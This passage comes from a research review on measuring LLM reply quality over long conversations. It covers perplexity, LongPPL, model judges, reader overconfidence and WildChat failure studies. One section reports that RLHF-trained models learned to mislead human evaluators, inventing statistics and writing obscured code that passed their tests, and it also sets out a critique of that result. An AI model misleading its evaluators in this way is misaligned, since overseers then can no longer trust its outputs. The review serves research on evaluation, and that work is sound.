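Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test from psychology, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. A model had to decide at each of 20 steps whether to wait. It stopped waiting before the end in 17.6% of 84,540 runs, and the researchers analysed the reasons it wrote just before doing so.

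Models that gave in late used more words that signal an argument, such as "because", "if" and "but" (3.74 per 100 words, compared with 3.02 for those that gave in early). They also contradicted themselves more often, in 2.8% of cases versus 0.8%. This is consistent with the complaint that text in long chats looks more carefully reasoned but holds together less well.

The evidence is limited, though, because a run ends when the model gives in. Each failed run therefore provides only one set of reasons, and the early and late sets come from different runs and a different mix of models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which tended to give in early, contradicted itself in 0.5% of its failures, while Devstral Small, which was prone to late failures, contradicted itself in 4.6%. The average could therefore rise over the 20 steps without any model becoming less consistent.

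The measures of argument words and contradictions also overlap. Bogdanov and colleagues count a contradiction when the reasons include both a statement for waiting and a statement for eating. "I should wait, but I'll eat it now" adds to both counts, though a person might say it without being confused. Still, the correlation between argument words and contradictions was only 0.04, and more than 97% of the late failures contained no contradiction that the method could detect. Bogdanov and colleagues did not analyze the reasons given by models that waited to the end.

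### Whether the prose itself changes over turns

Only measures of the writing at each turn can show whether prose becomes more polished as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) comes closest to asking people this directly, and it found the opposite. In the study, 38 people rated replies in a training exercise on negotiation. At each of 23 turns, they saw one reply written by a person and one by a version of Llama 3 trained for the purpose.

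Each reply received two ratings from 1 to 3, one for how natural it was and one for how well it continued the conversation. As the conversations went on, the model's ratings fell on both measures, while those of the human replies rose slightly. Relative to the human replies, the model lost about 0.02 points per turn on each measure, or nearly half a point by the end.

This is evidence against the fluency claim, but it comes from one exercise and one specially trained model. Lu and colleagues also asked people which reply they preferred. More people preferred the human reply at 20 of the 23 turns, but the preference showed no clear trend over time. A later evaluation of other exercises with a model judge also showed a widening gap.

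Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between two models on topics such as banning phones in schools. Vocabulary narrowed steadily, and most models increasingly repeated their wording from one turn to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between consecutive turns reached 0.67 to 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude.

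The models also hedged much less, with a score that fell from 0.387 to 0.098. This doesn't clearly show growing confidence, because a separate score for how firmly a model commits to its claims fell for four of the six models with published figures. The debates had mostly turned into agreement and compliments. Late in a debate on medical marijuana, for example, GPT-4o mini kept producing variations on the sentence "Your commitment is commendable." Each of these sentences is grammatical, but the repetition makes the conversation read badly.

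Repetition also makes text more predictable. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measured this with gzip, a file-compression program that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. Later parts of a conversation between models compressed to smaller and smaller sizes when gzip could refer back to the earlier parts. They compressed more with the history of the same conversation than with that of another, so the effect wasn't just a general tendency towards bland writing. Perplexity would probably fall for the same reason, and a researcher could easily mistake that drop for a sign of more polished prose.

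Neither of these studies measured accuracy. A human user would probably break such loops by changing the subject, but some repetition does occur in chats with people. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) analysed 322 conversations in which users sought emotional support from older models, including GPT-4. The models relied on a narrow set of supportive moves and tended to reuse them from one reply to the next. The study compared neighbouring replies, so it doesn't show whether the habit grows stronger over a long chat.

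Other features of the writing show no clear trend. In the real chats collected for *ThoughtTrace* (2026), the average reply length at each turn ranged from about 480 to 810 tokens and was slightly lower by turn 20. Replies at the same turn differed in length far more than the averages differed between turns. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) tested whether two speakers' sentences become more alike in complexity as a conversation goes on. For people talking with models, the results depended on the measure and the language, and only 12 of the German conversations had at least 24 turns.

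A quality score can also stay steady while the answers change. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, most systems scored lower on the second turn than on the first, then recovered on the third by giving longer answers that contained less information for their length. A listener who cares about brevity would have been worse off than the scores suggest, though three turns are too few to show a trend.

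Length is the only surface feature that several studies have compared with accuracy for the same replies. Laban and Hayashi found that shorter replies mostly did better. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) repeats their comparison for models that answer questions about a visual scene, sorting each model's replies into five groups by length and reporting the accuracy of each group.

| How the evidence arrived | Shortest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Longest fifth |
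|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one turn | 0.558 | 0.577 | 0.589 | 0.544 | 0.408 |
| Over several turns | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.410 |

When all the evidence came in one turn, medium-length replies were the most accurate, probably because some of the extra text was useful reasoning. When it came over several turns, accuracy fell steadily as replies got longer. The longest replies were almost equally accurate in both cases. The paper suggests using unusual length as an easily measured sign of possible trouble, but a long answer to a hard question looks much the same.

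Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, measured the length, readability and variety of vocabulary of replies in more than 84,000 conversations about money and health, the largest collection of real chats with measures of the prose. They compared these measures with how often users had to repeat or rephrase a request. Among short replies, a more varied vocabulary went with less repetition by users, and the link weakened as replies got longer. The analysis treats each conversation as a whole, so it can't show whether late replies read better or worse than early ones. Researchers could use the same logs to compare early and late replies, but they would also have to check the advice to find out whether its accuracy changed.

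## What perplexity and model judges can and cannot detect

Perplexity and a model judge's rating are the usual scores that need no answer key, besides the coherence and stability scores that Şenol tracked. A single decisive error hardly changes perplexity. A model judge can check for errors, but it misses many of the most important ones in a long conversation.

### One token in a thousand

Take a reply of 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, which gives a perplexity of exp(1), or 2.718. Suppose that one token decides whether the answer is right, such as the first digit of a balance, and that its log-probability falls from −0.1 to −5. The total falls by 4.9 and the average by 0.0049, so

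PPL = exp(1.0049) ≈ 2.732.

The decisive token has become more than 130 times less likely, but perplexity has risen by only half a percent. One unusual adjective elsewhere in the reply could raise perplexity by the same amount.

Even this small rise appears only if the model gives the token a low probability. Models mostly produce high-probability tokens, including when they make mistakes. In the ledger example, the model wrote a wrong balance of €340 in an early reply. When it repeats that figure later, it may give "340" a very high probability, so that the error leaves perplexity unchanged or even lowers it. Using a second model to calculate perplexity may not help, because its input would contain the same wrong balance.

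### A proof that confident models have blind spots

Veličković and colleagues proved their result for a task where right and wrong are easy to define. The model receives a string of zeros and ones, such as 01010, and has to copy it exactly.

The proof assumes a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most chat models, whose position encoding meets a mathematical condition called compactness, as most common encodings do. It also assumes that the model always picks the more likely symbol and that no probability is exactly zero. The strongest assumption is that, for some infinite string, the model copies every opening stretch correctly and gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

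Then for any small margin ε and any large enough length N, there is a string β of N bits that the model copies wrongly even though

log-perplexity(β) < −log(1 − γ) + ε.

Perplexity here measures how much probability the model assigns to the correct copy. If the model is certain of every bit in the first string (γ = 0), the log-perplexity of the miscopied strings approaches zero, the best possible score, as they get longer.

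β is a string that the model copies correctly, but with one bit flipped. If the string is long enough, the flip barely changes the model's probabilities, so the model writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The penalty for that bit has an upper limit, and log-perplexity averages it over the whole string. A penalty of 20 adds 0.2 to the log-perplexity of a 100-bit string but only 0.002 to that of a 10,000-bit string. The decisive digit in the 1,000-token reply likewise has little effect on the average.

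Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They compared a row of zeros with a row of zeros ending in a 1. As the rows got longer, the two log-perplexities converged, while the probability that the model copied the final 1 fell sharply. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early. The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary chats.

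Averaging is not the only problem. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence 1 − γ, and is right a share a of the time. Then

log-perplexity = −a · log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) · log γ.

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has an average log loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence has a higher loss, 0.70, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6 instead of 1.6. It would need to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model.

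Veličković and colleagues found the same conflict when they trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, copies with lower log-perplexity tended to be more accurate (r = −0.94). On 128-bit strings, copies with higher log-perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

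### Scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that perplexity is a poor measure of long-context ability because it averages over all tokens, including the many that don't depend on distant text. When a model answers "the content in line 12 is 45129", only the number depends on the long text, and the rest follows from the question. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended strongly on distant text.

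Their alternative, LongPPL, scores only such tokens. To find them, a strong model predicts each token twice, once from all the earlier text and once from a short stretch just before it, 4,096 tokens in the main experiment. The gap between the two is the long-short difference:

LSD(xᵢ) = log P(xᵢ | all earlier text) − log P(xᵢ | short stretch)

A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

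LSD(xᵢ) > 2 and log P(xᵢ | all earlier text) > −2

The first means that the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as likely. The second requires a probability of at least 13.5% and so removes tokens that are hard to predict even with everything in view. If S is the set of key tokens, the score of the model under test is

LongPPL = exp( −(1/|S|) · Σ log P(xᵢ | all earlier text) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens in S. If the 1,000-token reply had 20 key tokens with an average log-probability of −1, the same change to the decisive digit would raise LongPPL from 2.72 to 3.47.

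LongPPL needs enough key tokens to average over. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than ten because their scores sometimes jump to extreme values. Many chat replies would probably have fewer than ten. LongPPL also has no advantage over ordinary perplexity when the text is short. In a test of reasoning strategies on a small model, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

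LongPPL has a more basic flaw as a monitor of live chats. Fang and colleagues calculate it on finished documents, where the next token is correct by definition. In a faulty reply, a strong model should find the wrong balance unlikely even given the whole history, so the second condition would exclude the error from the score.

### Whether perplexity predicts long-context ability

Fang and colleagues compared both measures with scores on three benchmarks across a range of models. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure has a correlation close to −1.

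| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, also found no correlation, but they compared only three long-context models, far too few to rule one out. YARN had the lowest perplexity but found the right line in a long list 6.5% of the time, while LongLoRA, with a higher perplexity, found it 48.5% of the time.

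A more informative result from Hu and colleagues is that LLaMA2, which can read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, got a lower perplexity on whole books than two of the three long-context models. They acknowledge that their method of calculation favoured LLaMA2, but the result still shows that a model can predict the text of a book well from the preceding few pages alone.

In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) found instead that perplexity broadly tracked performance. They extended the context of a single base model, LLaMA2-7B, in ten ways, using the same training text wherever a method needed training. They suspect that earlier studies missed the correlation because those studies compared models with different origins and training data.

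The published figures only partly support this. Across all ten versions, the correlation between perplexity and the RULER score at 32,000 tokens is about −0.75, but much of that comes from a few versions that did badly on both. Among the five versions with fine-tuning and full attention, the correlation is close to zero. Two of these, PI and YaRN, both have a perplexity of 5.85 in the paper's overview, but their RULER scores are 57.66 and 36.95.

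A larger controlled experiment also found only a weak link between perplexity and long-context performance. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of similar size on identical data, varying only details of their design. After training on long texts, the models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 on HELMET, a long-context benchmark. Their loss at the end of that training, which is the logarithm of perplexity on the training text, explained 6% of the variation in scores. Perplexity on other texts, measured before the long-text training, explained at most 39%. LongPPL, however, agreed closely with both HELMET and RULER.

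The two sides are easier to reconcile if perplexity mainly shows whether a model works at all. *Giraffe* (2023) reports that perplexity jumps when a text exceeds the length a model can handle, but responds less to a gradual loss of ability within that length. The survey by Liu and colleagues concludes that Lu's and Fang's studies together re-establish perplexity as an effective indicator. That overstates the case for ordinary perplexity, because Fang and colleagues had to discard most of the tokens to get their result.

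All these studies compare different models on existing text, not one model's early and late replies in the same conversation, so even a strong correlation would not show that perplexity can detect when a conversation is going wrong.

### A fluency score that ignores falsehood on purpose

A model judge can assess meaning, but its score depends on what researchers ask it to measure. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) publish the full instructions they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 for rating fluency from 1 to 5. They told it to consider only grammar, phrasing and flow, and added, "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly."

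A second set of instructions, for relevance, also tells the judge to ignore ordinary factual errors. The ledger reply, "Subtracting €60 for ink leaves €280", should therefore get full marks under both sets, although the correct balance is €360. Each score would correctly measure what it is meant to measure, but averaging the two and labelling the result "quality" would hide the error.

Other studies define fluency less carefully. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares how three papers had judges rate fluency on the same collection of summaries. The collection's creators had defined fluency as the quality and grammar of individual sentences. One paper used that definition, another used a different one, and the third gave none. Their rating scales ranged from three points to 100. Two studies that both report steady fluency may therefore have measured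 different things.

### How far judges mix criteria

Scoring accuracy and style separately is useful only if the judge distinguishes between them. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, each with scores for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one underlying factor. The published results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style.

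GPT-4o may also favour long replies when it acts as a judge. Replies it rated as less concise got somewhat higher scores for style (an implied correlation of −0.29), but not for correctness (−0.03). However, conciseness here is GPT-4o's own rating, not a word count. Judges may also favour familiar or predictable text, which would matter in long chats that grow repetitive, but good recent measurements of this are hard to find.

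A judge's scores for correctness and style may correlate highly because a strong model writes replies that are both correct and well written, not because the judge confuses the two. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, addresses this problem by removing the part of each score that the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity explain, then checking whether the remaining parts still correlate. If they do, one good feature is probably raising the scores for others, which psychologists call a halo effect.

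The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 across twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Of two groups of trained human raters, one had almost no halo (0.00 to 0.07) and the other had 0.26, the same as the judges' average. So judges mix criteria, but on average no more than some trained people do. A common precaution is to have the judge assess one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main experiments.

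### When a steady score is only noise

A steady quality score is weak evidence of steady quality if the judge could not have detected a decline. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated verdicts at a temperature of 1.0 differed from the first 13.6% of the time on average. Averaging several verdicts reduces this inconsistency, but the least stable questions needed at least 15 verdicts to reach 90% reliability.

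*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates the smallest difference that judged benchmarks can reliably show. This minimum ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the benchmark, while the median improvement reported in papers is 0.28 points. All 17 improvements the paper recovered for MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, were smaller than the minimum estimated for that benchmark.

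The paper attributes this to scoring each reply separately rather than to language models themselves, which were more consistent than human experts in a matched comparison. Its title suggests having the judge pick the better of two replies instead. That is hard to do within a conversation, because the early and late replies answer different questions. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests if they all come from one developer. Judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so judges from the same family probably share some mistakes.

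### Judges on conversations with known errors

*Catching One in Five* (2026) is the most relevant test. It examined a deployed assistant that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia and has a built-in judge to check its conversations. People read all the transcripts in the test set and recorded the recurring problems. The judge caught well under a quarter of these problems.

The model judge did worst on problems that spanned several turns, missing errors about what was in the customer's basket or whether the customer had confirmed the order. It caught invented statistics and replies in the wrong language, which are visible in a single message. Long conversations make the errors it missed, which are failures of constraint tracking and logical consistency, more likely.

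But part of the problem was that the judge's instructions covered the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, not whether the basket was right. Judges do much better with a narrow question. The judge in SEQUOR, for example, caught nearly all violations of single rules. That test was also easier, because Canaverde and colleagues had models break the rules on purpose in single-turn answers, and deliberate violations are probably more obvious than accidental ones.

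*RankJudge* tests judges on pairs of whole conversations. One conversation in each pair contains exactly one bad reply, so the right verdict is known in advance. The judge is told that there is one flaw and given a list of seven possible kinds. A monitor on live chats would have neither piece of information, so a good result on this test could overstate how well the judge would do there.

Model judges can detect some errors. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5 marked down a reply that gave a total of 348 terabytes instead of about 148. It also mostly agreed with a human reader on which of two replies was better. But picking the better reply is easier than finding every mistake, and on the edited documents in DELEGATE-52, a judge's ratings agreed only weakly with the measured damage.

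### Checks that do catch errors

Model judges do better when they have scoring criteria and a reference answer. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges agreed less with human ratings when they lacked either one, and least when they lacked both. An ordinary chat has no reference answer, and supplying one takes more effort than any other part of a reliable check.

The easiest check to run is comparing a reply with a known exact answer, as in the tests by Şenol and Roig. Most of the effort goes into building the task, and the method covers only tasks built with such an answer. It can show that a model tends to lose track of balances, but not that it has lost track of a particular customer's balance.

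Checking claims against the full text of their sources works on open-ended answers. HalluHard's judge does this, but it has to fetch and read a document for every reference. The judge is also a model, so it makes some mistakes.

A program can compare the original and edited versions of a document part by part, as in DELEGATE-52. This catches a wrong amount in a document that looks complete, but each field needs its own program, and the comparison works only when the original shows what the result should be.

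A company could build a small check of this kind for the workshop budget. The program would keep the €3,000 limit and the agreed prices in a table, add each new cost and compare the total with the limit. It would flag the dinner cruise because €3,340 is over the limit, however fluent the reply is. The weak point is filling in the table. If a language model extracts the prices from the chat and misses one, the total will be too low and the program may not flag an overspend.

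## Whether people notice: reader experiments and chat logs

The masking claim applies to readers as well as automatic scores. A careful reader would catch the mistake in the dinner cruise reply, but people don't always check. In the experiments below, readers judge only single answers. Chat logs cover whole conversations, but they contain only what users typed, so a user who spotted a mistake and gave up looks the same as one who believed it.

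### Simple words and a confident tone

Fluent prose could mislead if readers take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested something close to this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using five models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about style. One pair of instructions asked for either short words, as if for a child, or long words and technical terms, and another pair asked for either a cautious or an authoritative tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 of these texts, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true rates.

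Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in simple texts as in complex ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. Tone affected their judgments more clearly. They missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

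An assertive tone also made crowdworkers more likely to miss cases where a text misstated the material in its prompt. It had no significant effect on how many self-contradictions they reported, so the bias may not extend to every kind of reasoning failure. The researchers' labels are also an imperfect standard, because the researchers had a hypothesis to test.

In an earlier part of the study, less than 1% of the texts contained grammar or spelling errors, even with 2023 models. When almost every text is fluent, fluency can't help readers tell good texts from bad ones. But readers' impressions of other qualities do seem to influence their separate judgements. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a text that answered a different prompt, they rightly called it irrelevant, but also marked it down for factual errors and contradictions. Trained essay raters and model judges show a similar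 halo effect.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers chose a mix of questions on which the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

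They scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table compares scores for the participants, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, with scores for the models' internal probabilities.

| Model and questions | Model's own probabilities | Participants |
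|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had usable information about which of their answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The shortest stated only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily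 be due to chance.

Each question appeared about equally often at each length, so easier questions can't explain the extra confidence. However, longer explanations also contain more arguments, and the experiment doesn't show whether the arguments or the added prose persuaded people.

Participants were less confident in answers that said "I am somewhat sure," and even less confident in those that said "I am not sure." When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence tracked correctness more closely. A confident tone therefore misleads partly because readers reasonably expect it to indicate that an answer is likely to be correct.

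These participants also had little chance of checking the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. A user who knows the workshop budget is much better able to check an answer about it.

A newer experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy, though it doesn't replicate the first. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Across 700 questions, a two-point gain could easily be chance.

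Readers can also be overconfident about text that models didn't write. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using either a model's explanation or retrieved passages. Their average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was lower with the model's explanations than with the passages.

### Training on human approval

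Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate replies, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chat model is trained to write replies with high predicted ratings. If raters miss errors in persuasive text, this training could teach a model to be persuasive instead of correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted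 a wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard with the trained model, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

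After training, the reading model's arguments were more locally coherent but its answers were no more accurate, which fits the complaint about fluent but wrong replies. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and readers caught this easily. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree.

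The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and this hid their errors. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on a few tests, and the faulty programs often passed them all.

Participants also had only three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, and few people could read that much carefully in that time. The result therefore applies to hurried readers, who may still include many chatbot users.

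Whether ordinary RLHF has this effect is much less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that bugs in the training set-up produced much of it. A longer account on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, explains that the code cut each reading passage to 482 tokens during training, so in most cases the model lacked the information to answer correctly. The model that scored its arguments didn't receive the passage at all. Neither model could learn that correct answers led to higher reward, so training could only improve how correct the answers sounded.

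Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chat preferences, using the full passages, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose with the predicted ratings. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the written reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply overall but no longer fell as the ratings rose. The newer model or the written reasoning must therefore have helped fix the original problem, although Chandna and colleagues attribute it entirely to the missing text.

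In a response published with the critique, the original team says that truncation is common in popular training software. They withheld the passage from the scoring model on purpose, to imitate supervisors without time to check. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so its measurements stand. People accepted more wrong answers from these particular models after training. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained to be correct misled people far less often when they gave wrong answers, which suggests that the quality of the training signal is what matters.

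### Failures that leave no trace in the log

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined how often users of a real chat service react when something goes wrong. They sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from users who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when the service ran mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Something went wrong in 62,557 of them.

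| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible: the user did not react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and not others | 5,557 | 9% |

A reaction could be a correction, an expression of frustration or a repeated request. Potts and Sudhof also sorted the invisible failures into patterns. In "the confidence trap", the model confidently gives wrong information and the user accepts it, much as the masking claim describes. In "the silent mismatch", the model answers a slightly different question, but plausibly enough that the user doesn't object. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the user stops writing before the problem is solved.

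The 79% is not the share of failures that users overlook, because it includes walkaways, in which someone may see at once that an answer is useless and close the window. Nearly every failure in a single-message conversation also counts as invisible, since a user has to write again to react. In this sample, 63% of the conversations had a single turn. If every failure in those conversations were invisible, half of the failures in longer ones were, and both kinds of conversation failed equally often, the overall share would be 0.63 × 100% + 0.37 × 50%, or about 82%. The definition almost by itself would therefore produce a figure close to 79%.

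### How far to trust the labels

Three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, first tagged each turn with up to 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Opus 4.6 then classified each conversation from a short report of these tags, without seeing the conversation itself.

To test this method, Potts and Sudhof had GPT-5.4 classify 10,000 conversations as well. The two models agreed 94% of the time. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

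κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the models read the raw conversations instead of the reports, they agreed in 75% of cases on whether a failure was invisible. The published κ of 0.46 implies that chance would have produced about 54% agreement. When they read the reports, agreement rose to 91% and κ to 0.83.

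The method itself produces part of that improvement. Both models read the same report, which also stated where the taggers had agreed, so high agreement mainly shows that the models applied the same rules to the same evidence. If all the taggers missed an error, neither model could find it. Agreement on the tags was much lower, with a κ of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. The pattern closest to losing the thread, which Potts and Sudhof call "the drift", had a κ of only 0.32 even with the reports.

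Potts and Sudhof reviewed many conversations by hand to develop the categories, but they don't report how often the models' final labels matched human labels. They argue that the annotating models can reliably detect failures because they are far more capable than the models in the logs. This is plausible when the failure is a wrong fact, but less so when spotting it depends on knowing what the user wanted.

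An update to the study had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the messages from 2,000 single-turn conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user read the new replies. The update also contains no long conversations, so it can't show whether the newer models do better over many turns.

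### Why failures are more visible in longer conversations

Potts and Sudhof found that 50% of failures were invisible in conversations with more than one turn, compared with 79% overall. This is the opposite of what we would expect if users gradually came to trust a fluent assistant and stopped checking.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. If 41.7% of all single-turn conversations had failed, at least 64% of the failures in longer conversations would have to be invisible for the overall figure to be 79%. That would still be a drop, but a smaller one. Users also missed something in the mixed cases. In one example from the definitions, a user corrects a factual error but doesn't notice that the model has dropped one of the requirements.

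In a second study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked at conversation length more directly. "Fluency" in the title means the user's skill with AI, such as refining a request over several messages and questioning the replies, not how well the model writes. The study covers about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The main analysis uses the 20,969 that remained after the researchers removed two large groups of unusual conversations, including thousands built on the same viral prompt.

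The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. They also brought harder tasks. Of the most skilled users' failures, 59% were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled.

Potts and Sudhof then estimated the effect of several factors at once. Their model predicts the log-odds that a failure is visible, so raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change.

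| One more | Coefficient | Change in the odds that a failure is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.131 | 14% higher |
| Level of user skill (of four) | 0.691 | about double |
| Point of task complexity (of five) | −0.463 | 37% lower |

Visibility rises with the number of turns, even among users of similar skill with tasks of similar difficulty. It falls as tasks get harder, as the masking claim would predict, presumably because errors in harder tasks are harder to spot.

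The effect of skill is partly circular, because the model rated users' skill by behaviour such as critical questions and repeated refinement, and objecting to a mistake is an example of that behaviour.

The effect of conversation length on noticing errors is hard to measure for a similar reason, since noticing an error may lengthen the conversation. Suppose 1,000 users each get a wrong first reply and 300 notice, of whom 200 write back to complain and 100 leave. Of the 700 who don't notice, 210 make another request and 490 leave satisfied.

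| | Noticed the error | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Left after one turn | 100 | 490 |
| Wrote again | 200 | 210 |

In the log, 800 of the 1,000 failures (80%) are invisible. In the 410 conversations that continued, 210 failures (51%) are invisible. These invented numbers nearly match the published 79% and 50%, although every user had the same 30% chance of noticing. Selection of this kind could therefore produce the whole pattern even if long conversations don't make anyone more alert.

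Neither study tests this explanation. The regression gives a single slope for conversations of all lengths, and much of that slope could come from the difference between one turn and two, because users can't react to a reply until their second turn. The tags are attached to individual turns, so a researcher could run a better test by taking every faulty reply that the user answered and checking whether the next message reacted to the fault. If users reacted at the same rate at turn 20 as at turn 2, that would favour selection, whereas a falling rate would mean they were growing less watchful. This test would still miss people who notice an error and carry on without comment.

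The odds of success also fell by about 21% with each turn. This is weak evidence that models get worse, because Potts and Sudhof count a conversation as successful only if it contains no sign of failure, and longer conversations have more chances to fail. Failed attempts also make conversations longer.

Differences between topics suggest that whether people notice failures depends more on whether they can check the reply than on how long the conversation is. In the first study, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a user can run the code and see it break. Users can't test a reply about the novels in a research paper this way.

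### What developers say about long sessions

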